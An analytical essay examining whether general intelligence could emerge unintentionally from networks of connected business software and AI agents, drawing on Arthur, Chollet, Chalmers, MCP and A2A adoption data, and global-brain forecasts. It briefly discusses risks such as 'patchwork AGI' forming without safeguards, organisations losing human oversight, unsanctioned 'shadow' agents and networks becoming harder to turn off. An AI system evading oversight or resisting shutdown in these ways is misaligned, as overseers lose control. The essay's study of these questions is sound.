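# Whether general intelligence could arise unintentionally from digitised systems

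## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system able to do the cognitive tasks that people can routinely do. Writers on the subject usually picture it as the product of a laboratory that set out to build it. A smaller group has proposed that general intelligence could instead arise unintentionally, as a by-product of digitisation, the long process by which organisations move their records, decisions and procedures from people and paper to connected software.

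The claim is that connecting enough specialised systems, within firms and between them, might produce a system with general intelligence, meaning one that can handle any problem a person could, even if nobody intends to build it. A specialised system does one kind of task and cannot take on others unless somebody rebuilds or retrains it. A furniture retailer, for example, might buy separate programs to reorder stock, adjust prices to demand, screen job applications and plan deliveries. At first, staff carry figures from one program to the next. Then, to save time, someone connects pricing to stock, so that a surplus of sofas automatically lowers their price. A year later, a forecast of higher sales opens vacancies in the warehouse, and the cost of filling them feeds back into the delivery plan. Each connection has a modest purpose and an owner who could explain it, but nobody at the firm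 has asked for a system that can run a furniture business, let alone one with general intelligence.

In *The second economy* (2011), the economist W. Brian Arthur used that name for the digitised business processes that run and trigger one another without people. He did not predict artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mohammed Gharbawi goes further in *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. He suggests that AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) might together give rise to general intelligence without any overall design, even if each agent is narrow. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a version of this idea "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) and ask for safeguards against it.

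### Two ways of being general

Arthur uses a definition of "intelligence" that is easy to meet. He writes that biologists call an organism intelligent if it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately, as the bacterium *E. coli* does when it swims towards glucose. By that standard, the retailer's stock program is already intelligent when it is installed. General intelligence requires much more, namely the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not prepared for. Researchers disagree about whether the range of tasks or the ability to handle unfamiliar ones matters more.

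Some researchers define general intelligence by its breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities cover at least as wide a range as a well-educated adult's and work at least as well. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It has ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing. Each is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, though newer models have come out since. GPT-5 got the full ten points each for mathematics, reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from recent experience.

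GPT-5's total of 57 hides that zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading the total alone, because a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further, treating general intelligence as adequacy in every domain at once. GPT-5's ten scores add up to a little over half marks, but their product is zero. A network of business software could easily have a very high average and a similar gap, for instance if nothing in it passed what the hiring program learned to the delivery planner.

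The other camp starts from learning. For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, since no one is born knowing chess. A chess program need have no such ability; the intelligence was its programmers'. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for the range of tasks in question, how far they differ from what the system has met, and what it had to start with. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces the idea to a ratio:

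intelligence = speed of skill acquisition ÷ (experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed)

Suppose two pricing programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level of skill in the same time, but one learns from ten million past sales and the other from two hundred. The second is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet also ranks systems by how broadly they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position does not generalise at all. A classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph it has never seen generalises locally, within a task it knows. Broad generalisation would cover a whole field of activity, including unforeseen situations. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The highest level is extreme generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features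 with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no example of this outside biology.

The two definitions overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues include on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage among their ten domains, but they differ on the kind of system at issue here. Suppose the retailer's network spreads across thousands of firms until it contains a good specialised program for every item on the list of Hendrycks and colleagues. It might score close to full marks for breadth, yet it could be only a large collection of fixed skills, with little ability to learn new ones. The test is a situation nobody prepared for, such as a new customs rule that makes half the delivery plan illegal overnight. If the network works out a new plan, it has general ability in Chollet's sense, but if engineers have to rewrite the planner, the ability is theirs. Chollet distinguishes between handling situations that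 the system has not met and handling situations that neither it nor its developers have met, and he adds that the difference disappears if the developers are counted as part of the system. A firm together with its engineers is already a general problem-solver in that sense, but the claim about AGI concerns the software.

Both definitions have been challenged. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by breadth leaves open whether good answers to a person's prompts are enough, which makes it hard to apply to a network that is supposed to run by itself. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise a deeper objection in *Open Ended Intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus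 Hutter's widely used formula says that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Weinbaum and Veitas object that this presupposes an agent with a fixed boundary and ready-made goals. The retailer's network has neither in any obvious way, since it is unclear whether it includes the supplier's ordering system or the bank's fraud filter, and whose goals count. Weinbaum and Veitas prefer to treat intelligence as the process by which boundaries and goals form. They admit that the concept becomes harder to make concrete as one makes fewer assumptions, and nobody could use their version to check whether a given network had become generally intelligent, whereas the definitions by breadth and by learning at least allow a test.

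### Emergence, and why consciousness is a separate matter

Joining software together helps the argument only if the whole can do things that the parts cannot. This is usually called emergence, which means that a whole has a property that none of its parts has, because of how the parts interact. That definition is loose enough to cover nearly everything. The philosopher David Chalmers (1990) remarked in *Thoughts on emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards would meet it.

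In *Where is technology taking the economy?*, Arthur (2017) describes seeing a phone app at a financial firm in China that lets a shopper ask for a loan. Some algorithms identify the shopper by voice, others look up bank accounts, credit history and social-media profile, and others weigh the results. Within seconds, a credit offer appears on the screen. No component could make that offer alone, so the ability is new relative to the parts, but it was entirely intended because the firm built the app to make offers.

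Chalmers (2002) later defined two stricter notions in *Varieties of Emergence*. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the level below, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce those truths from the lower level even in principle. His example of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. It is hard to foresee from the rules alone that "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid, will appear, but anyone can derive them by working through the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* makes a related distinction, in which only weak emergence is compatible with the view that physical facts fix all other facts.

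The claim about digitisation requires only weak emergence. If general ability did appear in a network of business software, an investigator with enough time and all the code and data could in principle work out why, without appealing to any new law of nature.

Even weak emergence may be unlikely in business software, though. In the 1990 piece, Chalmers says that a program in COBOL, a language long common in banking and payroll systems, hardly feels emergent, because programmers put in whatever complexity comes out. He considers a neural network, with simple units joined in simple ways, a better candidate. The retailer's system looks much more like the COBOL program. But Chalmers also takes an example from Douglas Hofstadter of an operating system that overloads when about 35 people are using it, though the number 35 appeared nowhere in its complicated design. To cover this case too, Chalmers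 ends up saying that emergence happens when a designed system has interesting properties outside its designer's goals. A joined-up firm could certainly surprise its owners in that way. However, an overload is a failure, and it takes further argument to show that competence could also arise unplanned.

General intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, is different from consciousness. In Chalmers's phrasing, a system is conscious when there is something it is like to be that system, and he regards consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence. The two are often mixed up in this debate. Vernor Vinge suggested in 1993 that computer networks might "wake up", and Weinbaum and Veitas mention a popular belief that the internet will one day become a conscious superintelligence. Gharbawi, arguing from the brain to networks of AI agents, says that the interactions of neurons produce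 both consciousness and cognition. Arthur is more careful and says that he does not mean conscious intelligence. The distinction matters because doubting that a supply chain could feel anything gives no reason to doubt that it could solve new problems.

### Three senses of "unintended"

A result is unintended if the people who built or joined the parts did not aim at it, even if somebody foresaw it. Commuters, for example, foresee the traffic jam they are about to cause but do not aim at it. The word fits three situations. In the first, nobody anywhere is aiming at generality. In the second, people plan each of the parts but no one plans the whole, as at the furniture retailer. In the third, somebody aims at generality but it appears in a different system. For example, a laboratory might be working on a general model when general ability appears first among the thousands of customers' programs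 that use its unfinished products.

Natural selection is the clearest case of general intelligence arising without an aim, since it produced human intelligence but had no purpose. Chalmers shows that whether we call this result unintentional depends on how we describe the process. Intelligence is a side effect if we imagine that evolution's goal is to copy genes or keep organisms alive, but it is an intended result if we imagine that the goal is to make organisms strong, fast and clever. These goals are only ways of looking at evolution, whereas the people in a firm have real goals. The programmer, the manager and the shareholder may each want something different, so the same outcome can be an accident to one and a success to another.

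Evolution shows that general intelligence can arise without anyone intending it, but it gives weaker support to the retailer's case. Selection acted on whole animals over a very long time, and those that coped badly left fewer descendants. Joining two programs to save a clerk some typing involves no similar selection, so anyone who relies on the comparison has to explain what would take its place.

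A market price emerges from people's separate decisions, without anyone planning the overall result. After a drought, a baker buys less flour and a farmer holds back grain, each for private reasons, and the price of wheat rises until people far away, who have never heard of the drought, use less of it. Tomašev and colleagues cite markets because individual decisions, combined through price signals, can give the whole system capacities beyond those of any participant. However, the people who run an exchange do design its rules, often with the quality of its prices in mind, so the whole is only partly unplanned. A market price is also a narrow example of collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group taken as a unit, because it does only one job.

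Language models are harder to classify. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and are not trained specifically to do arithmetic or give legal advice. If their builders had wanted only a better autocomplete, any wider ability would be unintended. But today's builders better fit Chalmers's comment on the neural networks of 1990, that people design the network at a low level and hope that complex abilities will emerge, and hoping for such abilities is a way of aiming at them. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a financial measure of AGI, which an AI would meet if it could generate $100 billion in profit. A large model from a company with such ambitions is an attempt at general intelligence, whatever its training target.

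The same model can still contribute to an unintended outcome once other people start building with it. Suppose that thousands of firms connect language models to their ordering and hiring systems, and that the resulting network can do what no single model can. The laboratory wanted the model itself to be general, and each firm planned only its own system, so nobody intended the network's generality. Or suppose an engineer installs a better orchestrator, the component that splits up a task, assigns the pieces to other components and combines the results, and this supplies the last thing the network needed for general intelligence. If the engineer only wanted to send tasks to the right program, the result would be unintended even if a colleague had predicted it. Tomašev and colleagues care about such cases because the developers of a deliberate modular AGI could build in safeguards, whereas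 people might not immediately recognise one that formed spontaneously.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for unintended general intelligence runs as follows.

1. Digitisation joins processes into systems that machines run.
2. Joined parts can have abilities that no part has.
3. Those abilities can become general.
4. Ordinary commercial pressure is enough to drive this.
5. It can happen before a deliberate project succeeds, or apart from any such project.

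Few would dispute that software now carries out long chains of business processes, but people can dispute whether machines "run" them. Arthur calls the second economy autonomous in the sense that humans may design it but are not directly involved in running it, which leaves open who sets its targets and who repairs it. *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, a University of Ottawa notice by Logothetis, reports a study of what happens when organisations remove human scrutiny from their core processes. It presents the loss of oversight as a risk, which suggests that people still oversee these processes in many organisations.

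The premise about new abilities is uncontroversial if it means only what the loan app illustrates. It is open to dispute if it means abilities that nobody designed. The argument depends on this stronger reading, because a firm that deliberately assembled a general system would have intended its general intelligence.

Most of the disagreement concerns the step from new abilities to general ones. Gharbawi offers ant colonies, human societies, trading algorithms and a StarCraft-playing system as examples of distributed intelligence, but concedes that his distributed systems clearly lack the agency and intentionality that he thinks general intelligence requires. This concession matters less under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not require agency. Chollet's objection is more serious. He argues that testing a system on a longer list of known tasks still measures skill rather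 than intelligence. The same reasoning applies to building a system, because adding programs lengthens the list of tasks it can do but may not help with tasks that are not on the list.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers cover a model's weaknesses with other components, for example by attaching a search tool to a model with unreliable recall. They call these arrangements contortions and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. Tomašev and colleagues see much the same practice, on a larger scale, as the way a collective gets around its members' limits. A network whose parts all have gaps can be general only if it is legitimate for the parts to compensate for one another.

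The argument from commercial pressure is about cost. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market develops for specialised systems and for software that routes work among them. This explains why firms would join many narrow systems together, but it may not explain why the result would be general. Chollet observes that success at a task is a good measure when the task is all one wants, but that optimising for a measure tends to produce shortcuts in everything the measure leaves out. A firm that pays for invoice matching will therefore get a system that matches invoices, but not necessarily one that can do anything else. It has reason to pay for general ability only if unfamiliar problems are frequent and expensive, and even then keeping some human staff may be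 cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues also expect a delay if agents remain expensive to deploy, because the network would stay sparse.

The premise about timing contains two claims. The stronger is that unplanned general intelligence could arise before any laboratory builds it deliberately. Laboratories are trying to build it first, and their models are likely to be the best components in any network from which it might arise unplanned. Each improvement in those models makes the network more capable, but also makes it more likely that one of the models becomes general by itself first. The weaker claim is that general intelligence could arise apart from any deliberate project. This could be true even if a laboratory built an AGI first, since a network of business software could still become general years later.

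## How digitisation joins business processes into a system that runs itself

The argument starts from the premise that digitisation joins business processes into systems that machines run. Arthur supported this premise in 2011 with two everyday examples, one of which was airport check-in. Twenty years earlier, a passenger handed a paper ticket to a clerk, who registered the arrival on a computer and took the luggage. By 2011, the passenger put a credit card or frequent-flier card into a machine and received a boarding pass three or four seconds later.

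Arthur describes what happens in those few seconds. Once the machine has the passenger's name, the airline's computers look up the flight, seat, past journeys and lounge access. They also check the name with the US Transportation Security Administration. For a trip abroad, messages go to passport control, the foreign immigration service and the systems that handle onward connections. Other programs start adjusting the seating if the aircraft is too heavy at the front or back. Inserting a card sets off this chain of events across several organisations without any of their employees having to do anything.

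The other example is freight passing through Rotterdam on its way into central Europe. People with clipboards used to register each arrival, check the manifest and telephone ahead. In Arthur's account, a portal now reads the shipment's radio tag, records it and dispatches it. The portal exchanges messages with the shipper, the suppliers, other depots and the destinations, and the system changes the route if necessary. Check-in mostly involves looking things up, but here a problem at one depot can change a lorry's route elsewhere without anyone making a phone call.

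Both examples show that software can run long chains of steps without human intervention. They give less support to Arthur's further claim that the second economy is "self-configuring" and increasingly "self-organizing, self-architecting, and self-healing". In 2011 the second economy largely ran itself, but people still had to build it. The airline's computer can query the immigration service only because engineers on both sides agreed on the query format beforehand. The freight system chooses among routes that somebody has entered, and it would not add a new port or invent a new kind of check.

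### A nerve net and a thermostat

Arthur compares these connected processes to a nervous system, with servers as the neurons and communication links as the fibres and junctions between them. He sees digitisation as giving the economy nerves, much as the Industrial Revolution gave it muscles. The comparison is with a primitive jellyfish, which has no brain but can sense and react through a net of nerves. In 2017 Arthur explained that when food drifts near, chemical sensors trigger the jellyfish's motor neurons and it closes around the food.

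He sets consciousness aside, and says he is not talking about human intelligence and has no interest in predicting the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. His three-part test (sensing, a change of internal state, an appropriate reaction) is much easier to pass than a test of human intelligence would be.

Arthur's own example, the bacterium, meets the definition, and so does a thermostat. When the room cools, a switch changes position and the boiler comes on. The definition sets no minimum for an internal state, so the switch's position counts, although one could object that it is too trivial. The airline's system also meets the definition, with far more inputs and responses. The definition gives no way of ranking the three.

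The difficulty is with the word "appropriately". Natural selection determined in advance which reactions were appropriate for the bacterium, as a heating engineer did for the thermostat and programmers did for the airline. If a hot lamp is placed beside the thermostat, it will turn off the heating in a freezing room. It is working as before, but its usual reaction no longer suits the circumstances.

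The airline's system would cope with many more surprises, but it has the same weakness. If volcanic ash grounded every flight for a week, the software would register the closures, update the bookings and offer people the next free seats, provided that someone had written it to do so. A clerk might think of hiring coaches to take stranded passengers to the nearest ferry port. The software could not do this unless somebody had already put coaches and ferries among its options. A system can therefore fully meet Arthur's definition and still lack general intelligence. Arthur says the second economy has no upper limit. He may be right about how many things it could respond to, but that number could keep growing without the system ever becoming general.

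### The size of the second economy

In his 2011 essay, Arthur also estimates that the digital economy will be as large as the physical one in about two decades. He notes in a sidebar that American labour productivity had grown by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year since 1995, and that studies credited digitisation with 65 to 100 per cent of that growth. He assumes that digitisation will add 2.4 per cent a year in the long term. If the workforce stays constant, output grows at the same rate and doubles in about thirty years, so output in 2025 would be twice that of 1995. Arthur counts the output added since 1995 as the second economy, which would then be as large as the physical economy of 1995.

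The date of the doubling depends heavily on the rate. At the low end of Arthur's ranges (65 per cent of 2.5 per cent), digitisation adds about 1.6 per cent a year and the doubling falls in 2038. At the high end, it adds 3 per cent and the doubling falls in 2018. Arthur grants that people can dispute the precise figures, but says the point is the scale.

The question remains unsettled now that 2025 has passed, because the second economy is Arthur's own category and does not match any heading in the national accounts. By 2017 he was asking why digital technology had not produced high productivity figures. He answered that gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what has a price. When free email replaces paid post, measured output can fall even though people communicate more. He imagines an economy in which machines supply everything for free, so that GDP is zero although nobody lacks anything.

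This is a reasonable defence of the second economy, but it undermines the 2011 estimate, which inferred the second economy's size from measured productivity growth. If productivity figures miss much of what digital systems do, they cannot show how large the second economy is. Even accurate figures would not help the argument about general intelligence very much, because they include gains from unconnected tools, such as a spreadsheet on one accountant's computer, as well as from connected ones, such as a freight portal.

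### External intelligence

Arthur's 2017 essay divides the digital revolution into three stages. Microchips made calculation cheap in the 1970s and 1980s, and networks linked computers in the 1990s and 2000s. From about 2010, cheap sensors produced so much data that engineers could build algorithms to recognise faces, speech and road scenes. Software could now make judgements that had needed a human worker, and other programs could use that software. Arthur calls this "external intelligence" and compares it to printing, which took information out of monastery manuscripts and let anyone build on it.

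Businesses could now treat these abilities as a library and combine them, as the makers of the Chinese loan app did. Arthur adds that the components are hard to own and tend to enter the public domain. If so, many firms can assemble the same parts for different purposes, and no one will have an overview of the results. He also argues that such a system needs no central controller. In the driverless traffic he expects, cars, road markers and signals would exchange messages continually, and the smooth flow of vehicles would come from the system as a whole.

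However, he observes that the algorithms were "domain specific", so one that could read lips could not recognise faces. A firm that wanted both had to obtain two algorithms and pay engineers to join them. The second economy therefore had better components in 2017 than in 2011, but it still grew through connections that engineers made one at a time.

### Standards that let agents find tools and one another

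The work of connecting systems by hand grows quickly as more are added. Ten systems that all exchange data with one another need 45 separate links, and a hundred need 4,950. If they all follow a common standard, each system needs only one adapter. Since late 2024, AI companies have introduced two such standards for agents.

The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes how it works. The host, which is the program that contains the language model, first connects to one or more servers that offer tools. Each server sends the name and a plain-language description of each of its tools, and the host adds these to the model's input text. When a user makes a request, the model selects a tool based on its description and calls it. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model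 uses in its answer.

One request can lead to several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting. The model may check the calendar, find recent messages and related emails, and read documents from an online drive. Programmers had set the sequence of checks at Arthur's airport in advance, whereas here the model puts the sequence together when the request arrives, so nobody has to write a meeting-preparation program. This is a much larger change than making systems easier to connect. The flexibility comes from the language model, which a laboratory built deliberately, rather than from the connections.

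Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents communicate with one another. An agent's owner publishes a file, called an "agent card", at a standard web address to describe what the agent can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that other agents can read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handover. The furniture retailer's delivery agent could in principle find a haulier's agent this way and book a lorry, even if no one at either firm had planned to connect the two.

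*We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the A2A specification makes authentication and digital signatures on agent cards optional. A firm that does not want its agents to hand work to impostors will limit which cards they may accept, and this brings back the human decision the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

Both standards have spread quickly, according to their promoters. Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (December 2025) reported 10,000 active MCP servers. By August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. The foundation does not give the January number, and OpenAI was expanding the feature at the time, so it is hard to tell from the multiple how many calls users were making. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026)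 lists supply chains, insurance and finance among the fields where A2A is in use, but an organisation can support a standard without running much on it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis, apparently *How are AI agents used?* (2026), of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads, so most of this activity was programmers' work rather than the running of ports or airlines. But the share of usage that went to "action" tools, which change things such as files, records and accounts instead of only looking up information, rose from 27 to 65 per cent.

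### How far firms have joined up

Most American firms still report no AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 per cent of businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14 per cent in retail. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives a national figure of 22 per cent by the end of July. Earlier figures are not directly comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function.

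Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found much higher numbers in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Much of the gap is probably because the Census Bureau samples employers of every size, whereas about a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. In that group, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

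The premise depends more on how many processes AI connects within a firm than on how many firms have bought AI. No more than 12 per cent of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in any one business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of questions in the Census Bureau's survey and found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, while distribution, production and sourcing, the work in Arthur's Rotterdam example, were among the least common. This suggests that AI has so far spread further in office work than in warehouse work, but it does not refute Arthur, since a portal that reads radio tags needs no AI.

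Much of the AI use in offices does not connect business processes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, and that roughly 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work. An employee who pastes a sales report into a chatbot and copies the summary into an email is still moving information between programs by hand, as the retailer's staff did. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme, 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations (Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners are probably keener on new methods than most, which makes the low integration figure more striking.

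Larger organisations have a similar problem. Apart from a small group of high performers, only a quarter of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI. The Agentic AI Foundation says engineers in supply chains and finance repeatedly found that agents built on different frameworks needed custom code for each pair to hand work to each other, and that they had to start again with every new supplier. The foundation promotes the remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the complaint fits the survey results. Firms are also adding more separate systems. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Whether this makes the problem worse depends on whether the new programs follow a common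 standard.

Firms that use agents tend to limit how much they do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) collected 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 per cent of the agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and developers restricted them deliberately because reliability was their main difficulty. Better models may have raised that limit since, but a chain that stops for approval every ten steps does not yet run itself in Arthur's sense.

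Managers don't know about some connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents a detector for agents that run on company computers without permission. It notes that an MCP server on someone's own machine runs with that person's account permissions. A clerk who installs one to save typing can therefore link the stock system to the price list without anyone else at the firm knowing. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on their employees' use of it. Of everything in the evidence, these unplanned links are the most similar to the way the retailer's network grew, but they may well break when an employee changes jobs, because the settings are stored in her user profile.

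## Whether connecting enough machines is sufficient for intelligence

The oldest version of the claim is that a network will become intelligent once it contains enough machines and enough links between them, whatever the machines were made for. It does not require language models or agent protocols. If it is true, firms' slow progress in connecting their software only delays the result. However, few of the people associated with the idea believe it in quite that form, and the conditions they add weaken it considerably.

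### Forecasts of an intelligent network

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence. One is that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The others are an intelligent computer, much closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

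Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought that people overlooked the network route because it seemed mundane. He argued that every improvement in how people find and share information adds something to natural intelligence, and that the developers mostly don't recognise this. He suspected that the internet might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else. His evidence was modest, a belief that the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity if administrators could not get help from one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

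Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That period is not over, and the prediction covers all four routes. If a laboratory built a superhuman model in 2029, he would be right about the date, but this would not support his idea about networks. It is also unclear what would count as success for a network that includes its users. Scientists who work together online already solve problems that none of them could solve alone, but much of the intelligence involved is their own. Vinge described failure as a world where hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. This tests whether hardware keeps improving, but a network could fail to become intelligent even if it did.

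In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the bolder forecast that the internet would grow "over the next couple decades" into a largely autonomous intelligent system, which he called a World Wide Brain. An online library lists the essay as *World Wide Brain* and dates it to 2002, but Goertzel probably wrote it in about 1996, since he mentions a book due out in 1997 as forthcoming.

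Goertzel's main argument was that no single computer of the time had enough power to support human-level intelligence, but all the computers on the Web together did. He thought building one huge machine for the purpose would not work as well. If engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and took three years, chip speeds would double twice, and the finished machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips. The Web avoids this problem because people keep replacing the computers on it. Goertzel imagined each web page, with a small program attached, acting somewhat like a group of neurons, and the links between pages acting like the connections between those groups.

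The two decades ended in 2016 if counted from 1996, and in 2022 if counted from 2002. The Web gained enormous computing power in that time without becoming an autonomous mind, which suggests that computing power was not the main thing missing. In his defence, Goertzel denied that connection alone was enough. He wrote that a random population of agents would no more form a Web mind than groups of brain cells joined at random would form a working cortex. In his view, an intelligent system needs "clever organization" as well as clever parts.

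Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, expected people to supply some of that organisation. In an interview with Goertzel for the think tank IEET, he said that the "global brain" is too complex for anyone to design in full, but that people can help it develop by designing parts of it, such as the Web and Wikipedia. The furniture retailer's case is similar.

Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* describes how such a network might work. Software would learn associations between documents and use them to guide the spread of "thoughts" across the Web, much as a brain does. Heylighen and a colleague experimented with links that adapt in this way. For example, if many readers of a page about gout went on to a page about kidney stones, the link between the two could grow stronger, so that later readers would find it sooner. *The Global Brain FAQ* mentions other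 technologies that could contribute, including neural networks, data mining and software for group work, all of which engineers developed on purpose.

Heylighen predicted that the global brain's solutions would improve until it was far more intelligent than any individual. That is difficult to check without a date or a list of tasks. A good library already contains more knowledge than any individual has, so exceeding a person's knowledge is not enough to make something a brain.

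The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to make the idea falsifiable in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, an undated essay that mentions the financial crash of October 2008. He hypothesises that all the computing devices connected online form a superorganism with emergent behaviour of its own. The members of a superorganism, like ants in a colony, live fairly independently but depend on the whole. Kelly counts a device as a member whenever it is communicating online. This at least gives the network a boundary, which Weinbaum and Veitas thought one could not assume it had.

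Kelly distinguished four levels of what the network might be: a manufactured superorganism, an autonomous one, an autonomous and smart one, and one that is also conscious. He guessed that it had already become autonomous and was starting to become smart. He made a prediction for each level. For the first, he predicted only that the network would keep growing and that its energy use per kilogram would approach that of a living organism.

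As signs of autonomy, Kelly predicted that the following decade would bring more feedback loops, more automatic management of traffic and more "scale-invariant" traffic, in which bursts of data follow the same statistical pattern over seconds as over hours. Engineers can measure all of this, but it is weak evidence of autonomy. Earthquakes follow a similar pattern without being autonomous. Kelly also mentioned attacks in which up to a million hijacked computers flood a target with messages, but by his own account a master computer triggers them, so they serve the aims of whoever controls that computer.

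Kelly predicted that if the network was smart, it would learn more languages, answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off. Much of this has since happened, as users of translation services and chatbots can confirm. But we would expect the same if there were no superorganism and technology companies were simply improving their products. Kelly says that Google learned to spell by watching people who spell correctly, but Google's engineers wrote the program that did this. He also compares the big cloud services to an animal seeking energy because they build power plants where energy is cheap, though presumably managers chose the sites.

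A better test would be whether the whole network had learned to do something useful that nobody had tried to teach any part of it. Kelly's closest example is a disputed suggestion that internet traffic tends to organise itself efficiently, but engineers had written rules for managing congestion with that aim.

The evidence for consciousness is weaker still. Kelly cites a 2002 analysis of some 300 million packets, the small units in which data travels. About 5 per cent of the malformed packets had no known origin, and he suggests they could be signals the network created itself. But he admits that undiscovered bugs or hackers could also explain them.

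### Ants, neurons and routers

People who expect a network to become intelligent often point to nature, where simple parts do form clever systems. Gharbawi gives the example of ant colonies, which build, navigate and solve problems without anyone in charge. They do it by stigmergy, coordinating through changes they make to their surroundings. An ant returning from food leaves a scent trail. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent. Once the food runs out, they stop adding scent and the trail fades. The colony can therefore concentrate on good food sources even though no ant has compared them. Gharbawi makes the same point about the brain, in which no neuron is intelligent by itself.

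These examples are good evidence that a whole can be intelligent when its parts are not, but poor evidence that any large collection of connected parts will be, because natural selection shaped ants and neurons and did not shape routers and databases. Kelly notes that social insects can reproduce only through their colony. Natural selection therefore acts on colonies. A colony whose ants lay bad trails collects less food and founds fewer new colonies, and over millions of years this has fitted the habits of ants to one another. Selection shaped brains too, and learning then adjusts the connections in each one. When a child reaches for a cup and misses, for example, her brain adjusts the connections that guided her arm.

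A router receives no such correction. It passes packets of data towards their addresses, and a database returns the records that match a query. Kelly is right that some internet protocols respond to feedback, such as by slowing down when the network is congested, but that feedback concerns only the traffic. Suppose the retailer sends a lorry of sofas to the wrong city because two of its programs use different codes for the same place. The packets containing the mistake all arrive safely, so nothing in the network changes. Someone at the firm has to notice the error and fix it.

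Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* observes that our brains evolved together with our intelligence, so no one knows exactly what conditions a new kind of intelligence would need. It suggests that we may already be creating those conditions by letting machine learning loose among the internet's data, apps and sensors. That is possible, but not knowing the right conditions gives us no reason to expect that we will meet them by accident.

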